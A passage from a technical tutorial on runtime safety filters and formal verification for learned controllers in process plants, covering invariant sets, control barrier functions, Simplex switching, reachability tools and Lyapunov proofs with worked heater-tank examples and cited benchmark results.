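
When an engineer cannot show in advance that a policy stays within its limits, a safety filter can check each action just before it reaches the plant and replace any that could lead to a broken limit. The filter needs no access to the policy's weights, so the same one works with a neural network, a PID controller or a human operator. If its model of the plant, its measurements and its assumed bound on the disturbances are all correct, the filter can rule out bad actions, whereas constrained training only makes them rarer.

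### From the proposed action to the applied one

At every sample, four things happen:

1. The policy reads the state x and proposes an action u_prop.
2. A model predicts all the next states that this action could produce, including the one under the worst disturbance.
3. If all of them are acceptable, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
4. If not, the filter finds the acceptable action closest to u_prop and applies that instead.

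Steps 3 and 4 amount to a single optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_prop|² over u in U, subject to f(x, u, d) ∈ Ω for every d in D.

U is the actuator's range, D is the set of disturbances the designer allows for, and Ω is the set of acceptable states. For a linear plant and a set with flat sides, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve within milliseconds.

Suppose the tank in the example loop must stay at or below x = 2, and the disturbance d is at most 0.2. At x = 1.5, the highest possible next temperature is 1.35 + 0.5u + 0.2, which is within the limit if u is at most 0.9. If the policy proposes 0.5, the heater receives that value unchanged, but if it proposes 1.6, the heater receives 0.9.

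### Which states are acceptable

An action can keep the plant below the limit for the next minute but lead to a state from which no action can keep it there. Ω therefore has to be a control invariant set, meaning that from every state in Ω, some allowed action keeps the next state in Ω. If this holds for every disturbance in D, the set is robustly control invariant. A plant that starts in such a set can stay there indefinitely, so if the set lies within the limits, the filter always has a safe action to choose.

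In the example loop, all temperatures up to x = 2 form such a set. The hardest case is x = 2, where the lowest heater setting leads to at most 1.8 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.0. With a larger disturbance d, the next temperature is 0.8 + d, so the set stays invariant as long as d cannot exceed 1.2. At d = 1.5, the tank rises from 2 to 2.3 °C even at the lowest heater setting. Starting colder only delays the violation, because a lasting disturbance of 1.5 drives the tank towards 5 °C even at that setting. No filter can enforce the limit in this case, so the plant would need more cooling or a steadier feed.

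Here the invariant set reaches the limit, but in an unstable plant it can be much smaller. Even at its lowest setting, the heater can hold the runaway version of the loop only if it starts at 5 °C or below, so with the earlier limit of 8 °C the set ends at 5 °C. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the set ends at 4 °C, half the limit.

Dead time also changes the set. If the heater's action takes an extra minute to reach the tank, the filter cannot change the next temperature and has to predict two minutes ahead. At x = 1.5 after a heating action of 0.9, the tank could reach 2 °C in the next minute, so the filter can allow no heating above the resting level. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes higher-order versions of the filter condition for plants in which an action takes more than one step to affect the limited quantity.

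### Barrier functions

A filter that checks only the set does nothing until the plant is about to leave it, and may then have to make a large correction. A discrete-time control barrier function makes it act earlier. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. From every state in the set, some allowed action must satisfy

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − s)·h(x(t)),

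where s is greater than 0 and at most 1. The value of h is the remaining margin, and s is the largest share of it that the plant may lose in one step. With s = 1 the condition is the plain set check.

For the example loop, let h(x) = 2 − x and s = 0.5, so the margin may shrink by at most half each minute. At x = 1.5 the margin is 0.5, so the next temperature must not exceed 1.75. This requires 1.35 + 0.5u + 0.2 ≤ 1.75, which limits u to at most 0.4 instead of 0.9.

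The next table shows what happens if a faulty policy proposes full heating every minute while the disturbance stays at 0.2.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set check: temperature (°C) | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Set check: heating allowed | 2.00 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier, s = 0.5: temperature (°C) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Barrier, s = 0.5: heating allowed | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

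Both filters enforce the limit. The barrier filter slows the temperature's approach to it, but also restricts heating at the setpoint, 2 °C from the limit.

A barrier can also bring the plant back within its limits after an unexpectedly large disturbance. At 4 °C, no heater setting can guarantee a temperature below 2 °C a minute later, so the set check has no solution. With s = 0.5, the barrier condition only requires the 2 °C excess to halve, and any u of −1.6 or lower achieves that.

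Finding a function h that works for many limits at once is difficult, and according to *Safety with Agency* (2025), the safe set of a barrier function is generally smaller than the largest possible one. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems for linear plants by deriving h from a known invariant set. It uses h(x) = 1 − γ(x), where γ(x) is the factor by which the set must be scaled for x to lie on its edge. For the set of temperatures from −2 to 2 °C, γ(x) is |x|/2, and s = 0.5 again gives u ≤ 0.4 at 1.5 °C.

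The researchers, who work at Bosch, ran this filter on a real electric motor sampled every 150 microseconds. The filter needed at most 28 microseconds of computation per sample. Lowering s from 1 to 0.2 made its corrections earlier and smoother. The model had only two states, the motor's two currents, so the test shows that the filter can be fast but not that it can handle a large plant.

### Four ways to build the check

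| Design | Prepared in advance | Computed at each sample | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from verified controllers | Linear controllers and a proof that they respect the limits | Comparison of the proposed action with the verified one | The proof needs a linear model |
| Invariant-set filter | The set Ω | A set check or a small optimisation | The set is hard to compute for large or nonlinear plants |
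| Predictive filter | A model and a small terminal set | A full MPC problem | Heavy computation while the plant runs |
| Switching to a backup | A backup controller and a switching rule | Which controller acts | Abrupt changes and poorer control by the backup |

A shield avoids analysing the network by proving a simpler controller safe and checking that the network does no worse. In the example loop, u = −0.6x gives x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + d. If the tank starts within 1 °C of its setpoint, this controller keeps it within 2 °C for any disturbance up to 0.8. From 1.5 °C above the setpoint, the deviation at the next step is at most 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 °C. The real disturbance is at most 0.2, so the shield accepts any network action that keeps the next deviation to at most 1.7 °C under that smaller disturbance. This allows u up to 0.3, which is more restrictive than the limit of 0.9 from the invariant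 set, but the proof is simpler.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) build such shields automatically. Their program generates ten linear controllers and searches for a schedule for switching between them that provably keeps every reachable state within the limits. The schedule can change controllers every 100 steps. They verified shields for systems with 2 to 896 state variables. The largest took 49 minutes on average, and a system with 1,792 variables exceeded the one-hour time limit.

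They then trained PPO policies on systems with up to 224 variables. Without a shield, every system broke its limits during training, between 3 times and 3.6 million times. With the shield there were no violations, and the trained policy earned more reward than plain PPO on 19 of the 23 systems with reported results. The proofs assume linear dynamics, noise within a known bound and runs of 500 or 1,000 steps. The largest systems are also built from copies of a smaller one. The 896-variable system consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, each with its own random offset. A plant whose 896 variables all influenced one another could be much harder to verify.

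Predictive filters solve the MPC problem from the first section with a different objective: keeping the first action as close as possible to the policy's proposal. They need no explicit invariant set, because the rest of the plan only has to show that the plant can still reach a small terminal set without breaking a limit. In the runaway loop without disturbances, let the terminal set be the temperatures up to 1 °C. A five-minute plan can reach it from as high as 3.39 °C, a ten-minute plan from 4.35 °C and a twenty-minute plan from 4.90 °C. A longer horizon therefore recovers nearly all of the invariant set, which ends at 5 °C, but requires solving a larger problem at every sample.

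Switching is the oldest of these ideas and is called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an unverified main controller, a backup that guarantees a safe action, and a monitor that switches to the backup when a violation is imminent. In the traditional version, the backup then keeps control permanently. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to a neural network and retrain it after a bad action, which they tested on a simulated ground rover and an artificial pancreas. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable again.

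Opinions differ on whether an engineer must verify the backup beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that run-time checks can replace that verification, so the backup can be MPC or even a second neural network. The system must always have a safe plan to fall back on.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) combines a backup controller with the search for the nearest safe action. The filter simulates the backup controller for a fixed time ahead. It then chooses the action closest to the proposed one that still lets the backup keep the plant within its limits and bring it, by the end of that time, to a region already known to be safe. The paper enlarges this region, so the plant can operate over a wider range with the same prediction time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled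 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still relies on switching. It builds its run-time protection on Simplex and suggests computing the plant's possible future states in real time to decide when to switch.

### A reactor with a computed invariant set

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, tested an invariant-set design on a simulated stirred-tank reactor with a heat-releasing reaction. The controller sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K and the reactant concentration between 0 and 1 mol/L. Because the system has only two state variables, the researchers could compute its largest control invariant set, which covers the full temperature range but only part of the concentration range. Many states within the limits therefore lie outside the set, and a later violation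 from them is unavoidable.

They first used the set in training. The policy received a reward of 10,000 for each step that ended inside the set and a penalty of 1,000 for each step that ended outside. Every episode began inside, and after a step outside, the simulator returned to the previous state so that the policy could try again. Twenty PPO policies trained this way let the reactor leave the set in 8.42% of test episodes on average, compared with 34.30% for training without the set. Five times as much training reduced these figures to 4.84% and 14.58%. Results for the twenty policies ranged from 0.02% to 13.90%, although their training differed only in its randomness.

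None of this is good enough for a reactor, so a component called the Safety Supervisor checks each action at run time. If the predicted next state is outside the set of safe states, the Supervisor retrains the policy on that state until it proposes a safe action. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the Supervisor takes a safe action from a table prepared in advance. The proof assumes there is no limit on attempts, so on a real plant the guarantee would depend on the table.

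With the Supervisor, the reactor stayed in the set in all 10,000 episodes. The guarantee still holds after the retraining because the Supervisor checks every action.

Bo and colleagues repeated the test with random disturbances of up to 0.1 mol/L in the feed concentration and 2 K in the feed temperature. They used a smaller, robust set, and the Supervisor searched for the worst disturbance before approving an action. The reactor again stayed in the set in every episode. When the Supervisor predicted the next state without accounting for the worst disturbance, the reactor left the set in 28 of 10,000 episodes. Each search took 0.2 seconds. One retraining update needed ten searches, so the six-second sampling interval left time for only two updates.

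The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software behaves as proved. They do not test the assumptions, because the Supervisor's model was the same as the simulated reactor, apart from disturbances of known size. Bo and colleagues also use "stability" to mean staying in the set, which is weaker than the asymptotic stability defined earlier because a reactor can oscillate inside the set forever.

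### The model that learning was meant to avoid

Spielberg and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning because models are expensive to maintain, and a safety filter requires one again. But the filter's model can be less accurate than the one in MPC, because it only has to bound the next state and its errors matter only near the edge of the set. If the example heater could be 10% stronger than the model assumes, the largest safe action at 1.5 °C falls from 0.9 to 0.82. If its true strength could be anything from half to twice the assumed value, an action of 0.45 is still safe. With a crude model, the filter is therefore more cautious but still valid, provided the designer knows how large the model's error could be.

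That bound is hard to obtain. For the drone tests described below, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, set the bound to the largest prediction error they had seen while identifying the model. A larger error could occur later, especially in a process plant that fouls and ages. The filter can detect this, since a measurement outside its predicted range shows that the model or its bound is wrong.

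Some recent work tries to learn the filter as well. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep the quadratic program but let reinforcement learning choose its parameters, so they need no accurate plant model. The program's structure lets them certify that the learned filter remains safe over time. They report better safety and smaller corrections than with a conventional predictive filter, but have only run numerical tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) learns the plant model instead of the filter. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) is closer to process control. It uses a simulated polymerisation reactor and corrects the actions of a policy trained on recorded data.

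### Plants with many states

Bo and colleagues could compute their set exactly because the reactor had only two state variables. Bloor and colleagues point out that a single distillation column may have hundreds. The general method for nonlinear plants, dynamic programming over a grid of states, becomes impractical above six state variables, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025).

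Safe sets can be computed for many more state variables when the plant is linear. For a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, Wabersich and colleagues stopped a classical set computation after 24 hours without a result. An approximation built from zonotopes, symmetrical flat-sided shapes that a computer can store compactly, took about one second. The approximation lies inside the largest safe set, so it is safe but somewhat too cautious. Wabersich and colleagues recommend zonotopes for roughly 10 to 50 state variables. Predictive filters can handle more because they only have to find a safe plan from the present state, not from every state in advance.

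For larger nonlinear systems, researchers can train a network to estimate which states are safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* does this for a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities. The filter greatly reduces violations during training but has no formal guarantee. The paper also obtains a provably valid filter by simulating a backup manoeuvre, which works because a stopped car is safe. A reactor has no equally simple safe state during a heat-releasing reaction. Reactants already inside continue to react after the feed is closed, so the backup would also have to provide enough cooling to remove the heat they release.

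### Wrong measurements

The filter usually uses the same sensors as the policy, so a false reading can cause errors in both. If the example tank is at its limit of 2 °C and the thermometer reads 1.5 °C, the filter allows u = 0.9, and the tank can reach 2.45 °C.

If the designer can bound the sensor error, the filter can check an action against every state consistent with the reading. If the error is at most 0.1 °C, a tank that reads 1.5 °C could be at 1.6 °C, so the largest safe action falls from 0.9 to 0.72. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) applies this idea to falsified readings by enforcing the barrier condition for all plausible states. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), written for flight control, combines a robust filter with a component that reconstructs the true state from manipulated and noisy measurements.

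The method works only while the range of plausible states stays small. If the sensor could be off by 3 °C, the true temperature could be 4.5 °C when it reads 1.5 °C, and no heater setting could guarantee a temperature below 2 °C a minute later. A filter therefore still needs the redundant sensors, fault detection and separate interlock described in the previous section.

### Frequent corrections and chattering

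A filter can also cause the oscillation that designers try to train out of the policy. Suppose the policy in the example loop always proposes full heating and there is no actual disturbance. If a backup sets the heater to its lowest level whenever the proposal fails the set check, the heater jumps between +2 and −2 almost every minute. If the filter instead applies the nearest safe action, the loop settles at u = 0.36 and 1.8 °C.

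In plants with more inertia, even nearest-action filters chatter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that a filter that minimises only the present correction lets the plant come very close to the limit and then has to push it back hard, after which the policy drives it towards the limit again. This can also undermine the guarantee, because the bound on the model's error may not hold when the action changes so rapidly.

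Their remedy adds up the corrections over the next M steps:

minimise Σ w(j)·‖π(x_j) − u_j‖² for j = 0 to M − 1.

The filter estimates the policy's future proposals by running the policy on the model, so it can make a small correction now to avoid a large one later. The constraints do not change, so the guarantee stays the same. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone with a conventional controller that broke the position and speed limits when used without a filter. They made five flights of 497 time steps with each filter.

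| Filter | Variation of the action (lower is smoother) | Steps with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – |
| One step | 30.26 | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on changes in the action | 15.86 | 299 |
| Ten steps | 6.18 | 194 |

Looking ten steps ahead reduced the drone's swing near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more often but made smaller corrections. In simulation, the ten-step filter needed about 60% more computing time than the one-step version, but the extra time would rarely matter in a plant that is sampled every few seconds.

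Even with smoother corrections, the filter here still intervened in 39% of all steps. Intervening that often may cancel the savings that justified using a learned controller in a plant. Retraining the policy on the corrected actions can reduce the need to intervene. In the reactor study without disturbances, one policy let the reactor leave the set in 7.91% of test episodes before online retraining and in 0.02% afterwards, both times with the Supervisor switched off.

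## Proving that limits hold: reachability analysis

A safety filter corrects a policy's actions while the plant runs. Engineers use reachability analysis beforehand to try to prove that the policy needs no correction. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states. If this set stays within a limit for the next two hours, none of those starting states leads to a violation in that time. Simulation cannot prove this because it covers only the starting states that someone tried.

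*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that the exact reachability question is undecidable for nonlinear plants, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. Verification tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain every state the plant can reach. If this set stays within the limits, so does the plant. If it crosses a limit, either the controller is unsafe or the set is too large, and the engineer cannot tell which.

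### The network alone and the closed loop

Checking a network alone means proving a property of its outputs for every input in a range. In the example loop, an engineer might prove that the heating action stays between −1.5 and 1.5 whenever the temperature deviation x is between −1 and 1 °C. The policy u = −1.5x passes this check, but so does u = +1.5x, which heats a tank that is already too hot. Without disturbances, the correct policy shrinks the deviation to 15% of its value each minute, while the reversed one increases it by 65% a minute until the heater saturates.

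A check of the closed loop has to include the plant's equations and follow the effect of each action on the next measurement. Most tools do this by repeating one cycle for every sampling interval:

1. Enclose all the states the plant could be in at the start of the interval.
2. Bound the network's output over that whole set.
3. Propagate the states and actions through the plant's equations to the end of the interval.
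4. Enclose the resulting states and start again from there.

For plants described by differential equations, step 3 also encloses the states between samples. This matters for a reactor that heats itself, since its temperature could peak between two control decisions.

### How a safe controller fails the proof

The simplest enclosure gives each variable its own interval. In the example loop with u = −1.5x and no disturbance, x starts between −1 and 1, so u is between −1.5 and 1.5. If the tool treats x and u as independent, the next temperature deviation is

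0.9 × (±1) + 0.5 × (±1.5) = ±1.65 °C.

The true range is ±0.15 °C, because x(t+1) = 0.9x − 0.75x = 0.15x. The interval calculation gives ±1.65 °C because it includes a tank that is 1 °C too hot and receives a heating action of +1.5, although the policy gives that action only to a tank that is 1 °C too cold. The wider range is correct for the reversed policy, which heats a tank that is too hot and cools one that is too cold. Both policies output the same range of actions, so a tool that keeps only that range cannot distinguish them.

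The error also accumulates over time:

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed range (°C) | ±1 | ±1.65 | ±2.49 | ±3.91 | ±5.07 |
| True range (°C) | ±1 | ±0.15 | ±0.023 | ±0.0005 | ±0.00001 |

With a limit of 5 °C, the proof fails at minute 6, although the real tank has effectively reached its setpoint by then.

An engineer can reduce the error by splitting the starting set and analysing each piece separately. Ten equal pieces reduce the computed range after one minute from ±1.65 to ±0.30, and a hundred pieces reduce it to ±0.165. This works for one state variable, but splitting each of 12 variables into ten would make a trillion pieces.

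### Keeping track of where each state came from

A better method is to carry a formula instead of an interval. Suppose a network's output is always within 0.05 of −1.5x for x between −1 and 1. Substituting this into the plant's equation gives

x(t+1) = 0.9x + 0.5(−1.5x ± 0.05) = 0.15x ± 0.025,

so the next deviation is within ±0.175 °C. The opposing effects of the tank and heater now cancel, and only the small approximation error remains as an interval.

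A formula of this kind is called a Taylor model. It consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that the true value f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the stated range. The tool writes every later state and action as a polynomial in the same starting values, which preserves the dependence between them.

*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes ReachNN, an early tool that replaces the whole network with one polynomial. The tool evaluates the network at regularly spaced inputs and blends the weighted results into a Bernstein polynomial. It then bounds the approximation error and treats that error as a disturbance to the plant. The method needs no knowledge of the network's inner structure, but the number of evaluations grows quickly with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree 5 in each input needs 36 evaluations for two inputs, 46,656 for six and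 more than two billion for 12.

POLAR-Express avoids this growth by working through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, so the tool only has to approximate functions of one variable. A common choice is ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. On the range from −1 to 1, a straight line needs an error margin of ±0.25 to enclose ReLU, while a quadratic Bernstein polynomial needs ±0.125.

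An approximation that fits a single neuron more closely can give a looser result for the whole network. Wang, Zhou and colleagues give an example for the sigmoid, another common activation function. A Taylor polynomial approximates it with a smaller error than a Bernstein polynomial, but after each is combined with the formula for the neuron's input, the Taylor polynomial's error interval is almost twice as wide. POLAR-Express therefore tries both and keeps whichever gives the tighter result after combination.

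The leftover intervals can still grow through the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant has two state variables, and each step rotates the set of possible states by 45 degrees. If the starting set is an upright square, the smallest upright square that contains the rotated set is 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new upright square at each step ends with one 16 times as wide as the original. POLAR-Express reduces this error inside the network by combining the linear operations of successive layers before computing the interval. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

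### What closed-loop tools have proved

Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on 30 cases. In each case, the tools had to determine whether the system reaches a target or stays within a safe region. POLAR-Express settled all 30, proving the property in 26 and disproving it in four. The table gives the time to a proof, in seconds, for the largest cases that most of the tools could attempt.

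| System | Network inputs | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | α,β-CROWN with Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.7 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 45.5 | no proof | 33.5 | no proof |
| Attitude control | 6 | 8.6 | no proof | 1.9 | no proof |
| Drone (QUAD20) | 12 | 529 | no proof | invalid result | no proof |

The docking problem's speed constraint most resembles a process limit. The spacecraft must stay below a maximum speed that falls as it approaches its target, and the proof covers 120 control steps.

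The last column shows how much the dependence between state and action matters. α,β-CROWN and Flow*, linked by simple output ranges, proved none of the 30 cases and disproved only two, although α,β-CROWN is among the strongest tools for bounding a network's output and Flow* is an established tool for differential equations. Verisig 2.0 preserves the dependence, as POLAR-Express does, but its enclosures were much looser on the larger systems.

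The developers of POLAR-Express ran this comparison and chose the settings for every tool, so the rankings deserve some caution. CORA was also faster on two of the systems in the table. On the drone, however, its computed sets did not contain the simulated runs, so they were not valid enclosures. The results date from 2023, and several of these tools have had new versions since.

### Verification competitions

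Two annual competitions follow the same division between networks and closed loops. ARCH-COMP, which covers the verification of continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for plants controlled by neural networks, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). VNN-COMP covers only networks, though its organisers also accept problems from control.

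Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. Each benchmark had a total time allowance of at most six hours. For four benchmarks related to control, the results were:

| Benchmark | What the tools had to check | Network parameters | Inputs | Cases | Tools that solved every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
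| ACAS Xu | Advice to aircraft on a collision course | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | Whether a taxiing controller stays close to a linear approximation | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 9 |
| cersyve | Whether a policy keeps a system in a learned safe set | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 2 |

Tools now verify the ACAS Xu networks much faster than they once did. In the first verification work, cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds on each of the first 14 cases in the published list.

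Cersyve and LSNC-ReLU show that a network check can cover part of a closed-loop problem. Both combine the policy and the plant's dynamics into one large network, so a tool can check the next state by checking that network's output. In cersyve, the tools had to prove for all states in a bounded region that the safe set respects the limits and is invariant, meaning that the system stays in it. Half of the 12 cases had counterexamples.

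The LSNC-ReLU networks are tiny, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved the property in any of the 68 cases where it holds. The best of the other tools found nine counterexamples and no proofs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so its success is less surprising than Vibecheck's. A small network can evidently be harder to verify than a large one if the property has to be checked over a wide range of states.

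On a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 cases. It proved that the property holds in 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples in 17. These add up to 51, so the results must conflict in at least one case. The rules allow this if a counterexample breaks the property only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001. A plant engineer can avoid such conflicts by proving a limit slightly stricter than the real one.

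### The size of a real process unit

The systems named in these comparisons are mostly vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and drones. The closest to an industrial plant is a power grid, for which VNN-COMP includes a set of networks that predict how to operate it, with up to 402 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 cases in this set. But each check covers a single prediction, not the grid's behavior over time, so it avoids the accumulating errors that make closed loops difficult to verify.

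A simple reactor has few enough state variables for reachability analysis. The stirred tank for which Bo and colleagues computed an invariant set has two, as many as the smallest systems that POLAR-Express verified. The largest system it verified had 12, and the proof took nearly nine minutes. A distillation column with hundreds of state variables is far larger than any of these. An engineer would have to simplify the column's model or divide it into parts, and then account for the resulting errors and any interactions left out.

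The number of variables only roughly predicts how difficult reachability analysis is. A heat-releasing reaction can amplify small differences in temperature, which would make the enclosures grow faster, while a slow tank that settles by itself shrinks them.

### Working backwards from the limit

The methods described so far work forwards from the starting states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the states that break a limit to find every starting state from which the plant could reach them. It can also account for measurement errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a version for controllers that act on an uncertain estimate of the state.

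Let l(x) be the margin to the limit, positive when the plant is safe. For a loop with sampled control, the calculation starts with V = l at the end of the chosen period and works back one step at a time:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), min over e and d of V(next state, t+1) }.

Here e is the measurement error and d is the disturbance, each within a stated bound. V is the smallest margin that these errors and disturbances can cause from state x onwards. The plant could break its limit from any state where V is zero or negative.

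Take the runaway version of the example loop (1.2 in place of 0.9), with u = −1.5 times the reading and a limit of 5 °C. A thermometer that reads 4 °C too low can drive this tank past the limit, as the section on sensor errors explained. The backward calculation adds how the unsafe region expands as the period gets longer:

| Period (minutes) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
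| Unsafe if the tank starts above (°C) | 5.00 | 4.44 | 3.21 | 1.84 | 0.70 | −0.25 |

Within five minutes, even a tank that starts at its setpoint can pass the limit.

For a real system, a computer calculates V on a grid of states. For a neural network controller, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN at each grid point to bound the actions that the possible readings could produce. The loss of dependence that ruined the forward calculation matters much less here, because the true state is fixed at each grid point and the range of actions comes only from the measurement error.

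The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. The calculation took at most two seconds on a grid of about a million points. It proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the estimation errors remained within bounds that covered 99.68% of those observed in a test set. The proof does not cover what happens when an error falls outside these bounds, as about one in 300 did. When the researchers widened the bounds to cover 99.7% of the errors, the original steering gains failed, but they found others that remained safe.

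In another simulation, a rover with a neural controller drove in the dark, and its position error grew until it switched on its lights. The researchers calculated how long it could safely drive from each state before it had to switch them on. A plant engineer could adapt this calculation to find how long a reactor can run before someone must recalibrate a drifting sensor.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, on a simpler rover problem. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a period of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Most of the excess was a false alarm caused by the wrapping effect. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took about half a minute on a graphics processor.

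The comparison covers one small problem and a version of NNV from 2023. As with invariant sets, the grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points, and six need a trillion. For the rover with the lights, a grid over three state variables and time had 100 million points, and bounding the network's output took about 30 minutes. The method would suit a reactor with two or three state variables well, but not a distillation column, which has many more.

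### Using the verifier during training

If a proof fails, the engineer has to change the policy and try again, often without knowing which change would help. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead put the verifier inside the training loop. At each update, they shift the controller's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and compute the reachable set for each version. They measure each set's distance from the unsafe and goal regions, or its overlap with them. The difference between the two versions' measurements shows which direction is better, and they move the parameters that way.

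Training stops when the computed reachable set avoids the unsafe region and overlaps the goal. Safety then holds for the whole starting set, because the computed set contains every possible path. The overlap does not guarantee that every path reaches the goal, since it may include only some of the paths, or only a part of the computed set that no path enters. After training, the method therefore searches for a smaller set of starting states from which every path reaches the goal.

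This training also favours policies that are easy to verify, because a safe policy still scores badly if its enclosure is loose. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that it converged faster and produced safe controllers more often than the methods they compared it with. They tested it on a linear cruise-control system and a small nonlinear oscillator. Training would be slow on larger systems, because every update needs two complete reachability calculations. If each calculation took nine minutes, as POLAR-Express did for the 12-variable drone, a hundred updates would take more than a day.

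### The assumptions behind a proof

A proof applies to the equations the engineer wrote for the plant. In a small loop, those equations can easily include known uncertainty. If the heater in the example could be 10% stronger or weaker than assumed, the range after one minute grows from ±0.15 to ±0.225 °C. An effect left out of the equations can widen the true range much more. Suppose each reading arrives a minute late, and the tank's temperature a minute ago could also have been anywhere within ±1 °C. The next deviation is then 0.9x(t) − 0.75x(t−1), which can reach ±1.65 °C. This is the same figure that was far too cautious for the original loop, and the proof of ±0.15 doesn't hold for the delayed one. In LSNC-ReLU, the drone model is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's dynamics, so a proof about it applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the approximation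 error.

Most of these proofs assume correct measurements. Hamilton-Jacobi verification can allow for errors up to a stated bound, but a stuck sensor or falsified readings can produce errors larger than any bound based on normal operation.

The verification software can also be wrong. CORA produced invalid enclosures in the 2023 comparison, and Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Some of these may have been counted because a counterexample was missing, not because the tool made a false claim. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by an AI model. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check. Even a correct proof covers only the mathematical network, but the control computer runs a version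 with rounding errors and may occasionally miss a sampling deadline.

The proof also covers only a fixed time horizon. At one sample a minute, the 120 steps of the docking proof would cover two hours, whereas a continuous process runs for months. An engineer can sometimes extend the result indefinitely by showing that the starting set is invariant under the policy. In the example loop with disturbances of up to 0.2, every start within ±1 °C leads to a deviation within ±0.35 °C a minute later, which is inside the starting set. The looser interval calculation gives ±1.85 °C for the same controller, which extends beyond the starting set, so it cannot prove invariance.

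## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions

Even a reachability proof that can be extended indefinitely shows only that the plant stays in a set, not that it settles at its target. An engineer can use a Lyapunov function, the energy-like measure from the first section, to prove without a time limit that the plant approaches its target. The engineer checks a single step from every state in a region, without following the plant's path.

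### The three conditions

Let the target be x = 0, and let x⁺ be the state one sample after x under the policy. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on a region if

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region;
- V(x⁺) < V(x) at every state in the region except the target.

The region is normally a level set, meaning all states where V is below some value c. Because V falls at each step, the next state lies in the same level set, so the third condition applies there and at every later step. If the level set is bounded and the plant and policy are continuous, V converges to zero and the plant converges to its target.

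In the example loop with u = −1.5x and no disturbance, x⁺ = 0.15x. If V = x², its next value is 0.0225x², so V falls by 97.75% a minute. Beyond 1.33 °C the heater saturates and V falls more slowly, but it still falls, so the proof covers every starting temperature.

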